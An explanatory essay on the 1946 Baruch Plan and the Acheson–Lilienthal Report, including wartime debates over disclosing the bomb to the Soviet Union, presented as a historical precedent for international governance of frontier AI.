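# The Baruch Plan and international control of atomic energy as a precedent for AI

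## The situation in 1946 and why AI writers return to it

The Baruch Plan was a proposal for the international control of atomic energy that the United States put to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In the 1940s, "international control" meant binding international regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials and plants needed to make them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually if all countries would hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international body, the atomic development authority, and agree that no great power could block punishment for violations. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, had reworked the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a board of consultants wrote for the State Department in March 1946. The Soviet Union refused the plan, the talks had failed by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested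 its own bomb in August 1949.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since treated the episode as a possible model, or a warning, for controlling the most capable AI systems. Their arguments depend on some physics, what each side had in 1946, and the rules of the body where the two sides met.

### From uranium ore to a bomb

Burning coal rearranges the outer electrons of atoms, while atomic energy comes from rearranging the nucleus, the core of the atom, where the forces are far stronger. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, explained the process for laymen, starting with fission. Certain very heavy nuclei split when struck by a neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. With enough of the right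 material in one place, this process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Engineers can hold the reaction at a steady rate in a reactor and draw off heat, whereas in a bomb it runs away in a fraction of a second.

Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Much of the thinking of 1946 rests on this fact. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Because atomic energy needs uranium, control can start at the mine. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, can also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

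The consultants set aside fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, because they thought nobody could sustain it on earth in the foreseeable future. Weapon designers nevertheless found a use for it within a few years. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, date the first successful test of a thermonuclear device to 31 October 1952. These weapons need a fission bomb to set them off, so they still depended on uranium.

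A country that wants a bomb has to take three steps:

1. **Raw material.** It mines uranium ore and refines it to a metal or a salt.
2. **Fissionable material.** It turns the uranium into something that will explode, and there are two routes. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which will not do for a bomb. Less than one per cent is a lighter form, or isotope, uranium-235, which will. Enrichment separates the two until the uranium-235 is concentrated enough. In 1946 the United States did this in huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used enormous amounts of power. On the other route, operators put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, and chemists then extract the plutonium. The American reactors for this stood at Hanford, Washington.
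3. **The weapon.** Designers build a device that brings the uranium-235 or plutonium together fast enough to explode. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb plutonium.

An electricity company would also need most of the first two steps. It must mine and refine uranium, its reactors may need enriched fuel, and a reactor that burns natural uranium for heat makes plutonium whether or not the owner wants it. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) also finds that peaceful work and weapons work share most of their stages. A government could therefore build nearly everything it needed for a bomb without technically breaking a promise not to make one.

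Barnard and colleagues mention a responsible suggestion to bury the subject and make further research illegal. They rejected it, partly because they thought nobody could suppress the inquiry and partly because of what the world would lose. They relied on a panel of physicists that included Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer. The panel expected working demonstrations of atomic power within a few years, saw no basis for atomic cars or aircraft, and guessed that the greatest benefit might lie in research and cancer treatment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for people who work on AI governance, traces the preference for control over prohibition to this mixture of promise and threat.

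### What each side had

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had few of them. The best count, by Norris and colleagues, is at least nine in the stockpile on 30 June 1946, all of the "Fat Man" plutonium type that destroyed Nagasaki, and 13 a year later. A shortage of explosive castings and initiators (the parts that supply the first neutrons) held back production. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, gives year-end estimates consistent with that count, 6 for 1945 and 11 for 1946, and an estimate of 235 for the end of 1949.

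The historian Wellerstein (2013) notes in *Liminal 1946* that although the stock was small, American commanders expected to rely on atomic weapons in any future conflict to offset the much larger Soviet army. In July 1946, weeks after Baruch presented his proposal, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on warships. It invited the world's press and the Soviets to watch.

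People disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. In November 1945 the American president and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued an Agreed Declaration, which argued for international control on the grounds that the bomb was a previously unknown means of destruction, that there was no adequate military defence against it, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of it. Barnard and colleagues thought the claim about monopoly was perhaps the most controversial of the three. Sceptics held that other countries could not match the technical experience the Americans had accumulated, and that few had the necessary industry. Barnard and colleagues replied that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, that every country wanted that kind of industry anyway for its standard of living, and that other governments had an overwhelming incentive to try.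 The Soviet Union proved them right by testing its first atomic bomb in 1949.

The Soviet programme had begun during the war, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that the use of the bomb on Japan sped it up. Soviet spies had taken information from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs. On 25 December 1946, the first Soviet experimental reactor, F-1, sustained a chain reaction, less than a week before the UN commission's main vote on the American proposals. American officials knew of the Soviet work but not how far it had got. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, quotes an analysis by the American embassy in Moscow that referred to a "gigantic atomic research project". The American proposals would therefore have required the Soviet Union to stop a programme that was already well advanced.

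### The Security Council and the Atomic Energy Commission

The two governments argued the matter at the United Nations, then in its first year. The UN Security Council had the main responsibility for peace and security. Its five permanent members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any one of them could block a decision of substance by voting against it, a power called the veto. The General Assembly, where every member state had one vote, had no veto.

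When the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side surprised the Americans by agreeing to a UN commission on atomic energy. It insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. According to the Department of Energy history, the change mattered because most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, whereas the Soviet Union could block anything it disliked in the Council.

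The result was the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), which is a different body from the US agency of similar name. Its mandate stands in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, a resolution of 24 January 1946. The UN General Assembly passed it with 47 votes in favour and none against; four members did not vote. The commission had twelve members, namely the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. It was to make specific proposals for:

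- exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to keep its use peaceful;
- removing atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- protecting states that keep the rules, "by way of inspection and other means", against states that break them.

The commission could only make recommendations. The resolution also required it to work in separate stages, so that success in each would build confidence for the next. The resolution did not settle whether disarmament or safeguards should come first, and the American and Soviet delegates soon proposed opposite sequences.

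The main dates are these:

- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **24 January 1946:** The UN General Assembly creates the UNAEC.
- **16 March 1946:** The consultants complete the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.
- **14 and 19 June 1946:** Baruch presents the American plan, and Andrei Gromyko the Soviet counterproposal.
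- **30 December 1946:** The UNAEC sends the Security Council its first report, which ten members support while the Soviet Union and Poland abstain (the Department of Energy history puts the vote on 31 December).
- **4 November 1948:** The General Assembly records its deep concern at the impasse.
- **August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

### Why the case attracts writers on AI

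Three terms recur in these writers' proposals. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the processing used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who obtains the file containing them can copy it.

These writers return to 1946 mainly because the United States led in a technology that many people thought decisive, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving up that lead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a rare moment, and think the nearest parallel is the attempt between the wars to put aviation under international control. They also find other similarities to AI. Policymakers took the new technology seriously as soon as they learned of it, though they were very unsure what it would do. Many of them saw it as a threat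 to human survival. The underlying science was complex and moving fast, and an arms race had begun.

Nic Lewis, the historian at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, has also drawn the comparison. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos journal, quotes Lewis as asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" That was the month after Hiroshima, when the danger was plain and policy was still undecided.

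Zaidi and Dafoe identify several ways in which AI differs from atomic energy in 1946. Governments funded and ran atomic work in its early decades, while private companies lead in AI. Atomic plants were few and secret and did not yet have much economic value, whereas AI is spread across the economy, its science is largely public, and entry is cheaper. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than they can verify what others are doing with AI. A country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, and nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. In 1946 a catastrophic war had also just ended, and people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in ruins. Not all the differences count against AI agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946, with their incompatible economic systems, had more sharply opposed interests than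 today's and knew less about each other. They wrote that in 2021, and readers may be less sure of it now.

### Three uses of a precedent

How much the differences matter depends on what a writer uses the precedent to argue. People cite the Baruch Plan to support at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Some writers treat the plan as **a design to copy**, in which an international authority carries out the dangerous work itself instead of watching others do it. The 1946 design depended on uranium, a scarce material without which nobody could make a bomb. But by the 1950s, as Summerscales notes, prospectors had found too much ore for control of the mines to be workable. Anyone who wants to copy the design has to show that compute, weights, or something else in AI can fill the role of uranium. The Soviet refusal has little bearing on this, because a sound design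 can still be refused.

Others treat the plan as **a failure to learn from**, and ask what the negotiators should have done differently. Answering that requires a view about why the plan failed, which is hard to establish. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They also judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. These judgements are in some tension, because if several causes were each sufficient, one shock would probably not have saved the talks. Either way, it is hard to blame the failure on a single clause, such as the one on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe advise studying how the people involved formed beliefs and made choices, and putting less weight on how the episode ended.

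The plan can also serve as **proof that radical proposals can become official policy**, because the United States made the offer, even though the plan was never adopted. Zaidi and Dafoe say two conditions helped: a technology disruptive enough to widen the range of policies people would consider, and a sense that ordinary international politics had broken down. They point out that the United Nations Charter imposed nothing as binding or intrusive, and that nobody in the 1940s proposed anything similar for other weapons.

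Secretary of State James Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report as a basis for discussion and expressly not as official policy. According to Wellerstein, President Truman and his more hawkish advisers were not enthusiastic about it, and people took it for the American position because somebody leaked it and the State Department then published it under its own name. Baruch's version did have Truman's approval, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The episode is good evidence that a leading government can make such an offer, but much weaker evidence that the United States would have carried it out.

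## Proposals to approach the Soviet Union before and just after Hiroshima

By the time Baruch presented the American offer in June 1946, people around the American and British governments had been arguing for two years about whether to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before building it, before using it, or afterwards. Those who wanted to tell the Soviets early thought an offer that looked friendly in 1944 would look like a threat once the bomb was finished.

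### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England of the joint American and British bomb project. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from the memorandum of 3 July 1944 he wrote for Roosevelt.

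Bohr reasoned that other countries could also build a bomb, because the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than expected and scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. To prevent a secret race, governments would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another, and none would do that without a guarantee of common security. Bohr thought they should discuss such a large concession while they were still allies against Germany, because he expected them to quarrel over social and economic questions once the war ended. He also thought a government could judge whether the others were sincere only by asking what they would concede. Scientists who knew each other from before the war might make the first contacts.

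In a second memorandum, written in March 1945, Bohr described a modest first step that would reveal nothing about how to build a bomb. The Allies could ask each government what its attitude would be if the possibilities of atomic physics, which were common knowledge in outline, came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. He warned that if the Allies waited until preparations for a race were far advanced, raising the matter might look like an attempt at coercion "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

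Bohr said less about how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe note that his July memorandum did not specify stages, verification, raw materials, or what to do with existing plants and weapons. In March he added a standing committee of experts to adjust the controls as the technology changed, and a rule that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, must be open to international control. He believed that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once each government had thought about the consequences of refusing, and he made no provision for a government that still refused.

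### The rejection at Hyde Park

Roosevelt and Churchill turned the idea down within weeks. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they initialled an aide-mémoire of their conversation, dated 18 September 1944 (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). In the first clause, they rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an agreement on control. In the second, they promised each other full collaboration after the defeat of Japan, and in the third they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

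Roosevelt was not free to approach Stalin alone. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* recounts that he and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would give third parties information about the bomb without the other's consent. Churchill, who feared a "threat from the east", wanted the two countries to keep their monopoly after the war.

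The people around Roosevelt probably did not understand what Bohr had proposed. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, attended a White House meeting on the subject on 22 September. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), he recorded his belief that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and America keep the peace with it afterwards. Bohr's memorandum argued for nearly the opposite of that last point. Roosevelt was mainly worried about security. He wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had pressed him to see Bohr, had heard of the project. Bush discussed this the next day with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Bush wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that they saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet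 about the more secret matters.

Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers. Harry Truman, who succeeded him in April 1945, did not know about it. American officials had no authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. They sent him a photograph, which survives with a covering note from Churchill in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

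### Whether to tell Moscow before using the bomb

At the White House meeting Roosevelt had talked of sharing everything with Britain after the war, and Bush could not object in front of Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. He took his objection to Stimson three days later. As he reported in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he feared that if Britain and America kept the bomb to themselves to control the peace of the world, Russia would make extraordinary efforts to develop its own in secret, and the two sides might clash about 20 years later. Stimson doubted that he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss it, but welcomed Bush's offer of a short paper.

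Bush wrote the paper with James Conant, another senior science administrator, and dated it 30 September 1944. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely through an international organisation, which would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. They also raised the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs, as Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents. Bush and Conant had thought about inspection more than Bohr had, but Bush wanted to wait longer than Bohr did, and told Roosevelt that the government should disclose almost everything when the war ended or when it used the bomb. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the paper to Roosevelt.

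Truman heard contradictory advice soon after he took office. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the United States would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead. Two days later, on 25 April, in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) wrote that it was practically certain the country could not keep its position indefinitely. Stimson was of two minds, though. In his diary for May, as Burr recounts, he called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy.

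That month Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of top officials, to advise on using the bomb and on postwar policy. Bush and Conant favoured free exchange of information. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively recommended staying ahead while seeking agreements with Moscow. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the United States should disclose no secrets until international control was in place.

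The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by the physicist James Franck and six other Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many nations. It added that if an agreement looked unlikely, the United States had even less reason to use the bomb early, because doing so would start the arms race sooner.

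The Interim Committee did not accept a demonstration. Later in June, however, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, it recommended that Truman tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. The committee added that he might also suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace".

The Allied leaders met at Potsdam, near Berlin, in July, and dealing with the Soviets there made Stimson more wary of them. In a paper he gave Truman, Stimson advised going slowly with any disclosure until Russia put its constitution and its promised liberties into effect. The minutes of an Anglo-American committee, signed by Bundy and Makins, record that if Stalin pressed for details, the president might say he was not prepared to take the matter further for now. On 24 July, after a session had closed, Truman walked over to Stalin without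 his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Truman did not mention future talks. He also did not realise that Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

### Stimson's direct approach

Seven weeks later Stimson had changed his mind. In the covering letter dated 11 September in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he wrote that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal reform so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

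Stimson weighed two risks in the memorandum. If the United States approached Moscow now, it would be gambling on Soviet good faith, and the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner. If it kept negotiating on other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and make an all-out effort to build their own, and a lasting agreement might then be out of reach. He thought the second risk was greater because he wanted an agreement that would hold "not for five or for twenty years, but forever". He cared less about when the Soviets got the bomb than about whether they would by then be willing partners.

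After consulting Britain, he would have put these terms to Moscow:

- The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did likewise.
- It would impound the bombs it had if all three agreed never to use one in war without the consent of all.
- The three might share the benefits of atomic energy for commercial and humanitarian purposes.

France and China could join later, and the United Nations after that. Stimson insisted above all that the offer come directly from the United States, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference full of small nations. The memorandum does not mention inspection. Stimson relied instead on a lesson from his long life, that the way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him.

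Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show that opinion was fairly evenly divided, although the Department of Energy history calls the cabinet unenthusiastic. Six of those present plainly agreed with Stimson, among them Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Three wanted to keep the secret, including Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, who asked whether America would give everything and receive nothing. Another three wanted to delay or study the matter further.

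Much of the meeting was about giving away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. Truman had to point out that they were considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge. Patterson made the same correction afterwards in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, writing that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon. The public thought about the proposal in the same terms as Vinson. In polls that month, some 70 per cent of people and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets. Clearer wording might have won over some of the cabinet, but it would not have removed the opposition from the public and Congress.

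Meanwhile, Byrnes was trying the opposite method with the other foreign ministers in London. Stimson had noted in his diary that Byrnes was counting on the implied threat of the bomb. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, mocked Byrnes by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. Bohr and Stimson had both predicted this kind of reaction, although the ministers also disagreed about many other issues. Byrnes came home with little faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon and little interest in talks on controlling it.

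### From Washington to Moscow

Truman was due to meet the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in mid-November. With a week to go, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages:

1. All nations open their research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. They exchange practical information, for example on industrial uses, and set up a system of inspection.
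3. They agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States converts its bombs to such uses.

Byrnes wanted to know what would happen to the American bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves suggested in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the United States keep making the explosive material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would store it in bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could check the bars once an inspection system was working. The United States would give up only the ability to use the material without preparation, and would show that it was not planning a sudden attack.

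Unlike Stimson, Bush proposed taking the matter to the United Nations. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would first join Britain and America in proposing a UN agency, and many countries would then negotiate. Byrnes liked this because it let him put off substantive talks with the Soviets. Truman, Attlee and King adopted the plan's main points in their Agreed Declaration of 15 November, which Bush largely drafted and which called for a UN commission. The three governments that had shared the wartime project thus agreed on an approach and published it before negotiating with Moscow.

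In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned Bush's plan into a draft for the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe single out a change that let the parties begin a stage before completing the previous one, so that a dispute over laboratories, for example, would not have held up inspection. But during the Moscow conference Byrnes asked to add the Agreed Declaration's passage on stages, and the UN resolution of January 1946 kept the requirement to complete each stage before starting the next.

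The agenda in *The American Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the People's Commissar* shows that Byrnes wanted the Moscow conference to take up atomic energy first, but the Soviets moved it to the end. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that on 22 December Molotov accepted the commission but asked that it work under the direction of the Security Council.

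The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that the ministers argued about this the next day. Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Council but feared that if the Council also directed it, the commission might be unable to act without instructions. Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, objected that atomic energy was also an industrial and economic matter. Molotov repeatedly raised the Council's duties under the UN Charter. Bevin suggested that the Council might instruct the commission only on matters affecting security, and the final agreement was close to this.

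In those two sessions the ministers did not discuss inspection or the American bombs. The Soviets gave up little by agreeing to an advisory commission under a Council where they had a veto, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have accepted international control.

### Testing the case for early disclosure

Bohr, Bush, Franck and Stimson disagreed about timing and method, but their arguments share three premises:

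1. Secrecy cannot last, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would also argue.
2. A rival who learns of the weapon by surprise, or who sees it used as a silent threat, will distrust the country that has it.
3. Each side must open up for control to work, and it will do so only if there is some trust before the bargaining starts.

They concluded that the country in the lead should start talks early. In a memorandum to Truman, which an online archive posted as *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Acheson added that there were moral and political limits on using the bomb. If he was right, a monopoly on the bomb was less valuable than it seemed.

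Events confirmed that secrecy could not last, and it failed sooner than most of these men expected. Stalin already had his spies' reports, so telling him in 1944 that the project existed would have revealed very little. But Byrnes could accept that the American lead was temporary and still want to use it while it lasted. Answering him requires Stimson's argument that the terms on which a rival gets the bomb matter more than the date, and the failure of secrecy does not prove that argument.

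Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb project, so the news at Potsdam did not surprise him. He knew that his allies had kept the project from him while all three fought the same war. It would therefore be more accurate to say that distrust comes from discovering concealment than from surprise. If so, Bohr's case for telling the Soviets in 1944 was stronger than he could have known, because the harm had already begun. However, Stalin could have checked anything the Americans told him against his spies' reports, and a guarded disclosure might have looked like one more deception. Distrust also had other sources, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that it was growing from early 1945, months before Hiroshima.

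The claim that trust must come first is the hardest to defend. Stimson's maxim is about individual people, and in July he himself had doubted that any control body could work if it had to rely on a police state. Vinson reasonably asked what America would receive in return. Bush's plan needs less trust at the outset because it begins with low-risk exchanges and lets each side see how the other behaves before risking more. Bohr partly shared this view, since he expected governments to learn whether their partners were sincere by discussing concessions with them.

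Nobody tried either method during the war, and whether one would have worked depends on what Stalin wanted. Even if he was determined to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered, they would have lost little by telling him that theirs existed.

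## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: an authority to run the dangerous work

By January 1946 the United States had publicly committed itself to international control and the UNAEC was about to be created, but nobody in Washington had decided what the American delegate should propose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was the first detailed proposal. It called for an international authority to own the uranium mines, run the plants that make bomb material and carry out weapons research, while countries did the remaining work under licence.

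### How the consultants reached the design

Byrnes appointed a committee of five on 7 January, with Acheson as chairman. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them to study the safeguards that would protect the United States. At their first meeting they decided that they could not judge safeguards apart from a plan, and that the other members of the UNAEC would expect the Americans to bring one. They gave the job of writing it to a board of consultants who could work on it almost full time:

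- David Lilienthal, the board's chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that supplied the Manhattan Project with electricity.
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed Los Alamos during the war.
- Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company.
- Charles Thomas was a vice-president of Monsanto, a chemical company.
- Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric.

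Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and probably did most to shape the report. Summerscales calls him the primary author, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, calls him the "key author". All five men signed the report as their unanimous view, but its main idea is close to what Oppenheimer wrote in a 1948 passage, quoted in Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. He had always thought control possible only if people from many countries worked closely together. He thought atomic energy suited this because the field was international by tradition and no country had yet built up its own way of controlling it. Wellerstein, quoted by Summerscales, adds that Oppenheimer wanted control to rest on something other than secrecy. Uranium served that purpose because a country that knows everything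 about bombs still cannot make one without it.

The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, engineers and geologists. Barnard and colleagues recall that the difficulty of the problem oppressed them at first, and that they expected only to list several schemes with the strengths and limits of each. They started far apart, but within a month they had agreed on the essentials of one plan. They thought that any plan must meet six conditions:

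- It must make enforcement manageable.
- It must give clear danger signals, early enough for other countries to act.
- If it collapses, it must leave a country such as the United States relatively secure.
- It must develop the benefits of atomic energy as well as suppress the dangers.
- It must be able to cope with new dangers as the technology changes.
- It must involve international action and reduce rivalry between countries over the dangerous work.

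Like most people who had considered the problem, the consultants began with the idea of outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. They decided unanimously that this would fail, chiefly because rival countries would still run the dangerous plants themselves. They then considered what would change if no country had the right to run such plants.

If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation from the day it opens. Inspectors don't have to work out what the ore is for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called an unauthorized mine a "red light", because other countries would not have to wait for evidence that somebody was misusing the ore. The same reasoning applies to a reactor that makes plutonium.

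Acheson's committee saw a draft early in March, and the consultants revised it twice after long discussions. All five committee members then recommended the report to Byrnes, including Groves, who had earlier advised the United States to keep its lead. Groves conceded little by signing, because the committee endorsed the report as "a place to begin" and left the government free to decide later when to stop making bombs.

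### Dangerous and safe activities

In its chapter on safe and dangerous activities, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues against giving the authority a monopoly on all atomic activities, although that would have been simpler. The consultants thought a total monopoly would disrupt American industry, and that its restrictions would irritate people until they stopped supporting the scheme. They also feared that the authority would become inbred and bureaucratic if nobody outside it did serious atomic work.

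The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to any one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons, either with the plant as it stood or through "subtle alterations" to it. The three problems were providing raw materials, producing plutonium and uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and making the weapon.

Mining is dangerous under this definition, even though a country with ore still needs enormous plants to make a bomb. Running a reactor is also dangerous if it could start making bomb material after minor changes in its operation.

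The consultants classed an activity as safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons," whatever the operators intended. A plant met this standard if it had too little material for a bomb, the material was denatured, and the plant did not make large quantities of bomb material itself. Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, which spoils it for weapons but leaves it usable in a reactor. With some supervision, a plant whose material was either scarce or denatured might also be safe. A plant that used or made large amounts of undenatured material was dangerous.

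They applied these rules as follows:

| Activity | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority only | Provides raw material |
| Enriching uranium-235 by any known method | The authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority only | Produces bomb material |
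| Research and development on atomic explosives | The authority only | Turns material into weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone | No danger worth limiting |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Countries, under licence | Too little material and too little power |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries, under licence and with more supervision | Slow and conspicuous to convert |

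The consultants admitted that power reactors were a marginal case. They had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that would burn their fuel without making more, because there would be no place to insert extra uranium or thorium. To get bombs from one, a country would have to shut it down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build weapons plants. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few bombs.

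Countries could do this safe work only while the authority did dangerous work, because only the authority's plants could make the fuel. Those plants would also generate about one kilowatt of power for each kilowatt from a licensed reactor, so the authority would own about half of the world's atomic power. Countries would have to wait several years for fuel before they could run their own power reactors.

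The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. They wanted the authority's charter to settle the clear cases and the authority to keep reviewing the rest. They asked how the authority could take back an activity that new discoveries had shown to be dangerous, but left the question open. The question is hard because a country that had come to depend on its reactors for electricity would have good reason to dispute the discovery.

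### What the authority would own and do

The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the mines and refineries, and keep the stocks. Its geologists would keep looking for new deposits and for ways to extract uranium from poor ores, so that no government would know more than the authority about where a secret mine might be. Every country would have to let them in. Barnard and colleagues hoped the geologists would need less access as they ruled regions out, but wanted them to keep the right to return.

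The authority would also take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford and build new ones. Reactors that make plutonium give off a great deal of heat, and the authority would pass the resulting electricity or steam to the host country at the plant. The host country would decide how to distribute it.

More surprisingly, the authority would do research on atomic bombs. Barnard and his colleagues thought that a ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everybody ignorant of what was possible, which they considered dangerous in itself. The authority also had to know more about explosives than anyone else to distinguish dangerous work from safe work. If somebody could make a bomb from a new material, the authority had to find out first. A staff from many countries would therefore learn the best bomb designs in the world. The consultants could accept this because they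 expected atomic secrets to disappear once the plan was in full operation, and relied on control of the materials rather than secrecy.

The authority would lease reactor fuel to governments, which would make their own arrangements with universities and companies. A government that wanted a reactor would submit the design to the authority for approval and advice. For a power reactor, the authority might require iron or lead parts that nobody could remove, to leave no room for uranium.

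The lease would also give the authority's staff the right to enter the plant. Barnard and colleagues wanted to send working scientists and engineers, who would help the operators while checking on them. They expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. The authority could make checking easier, for example by leaving a deposit unmined if its output would be hard to audit.

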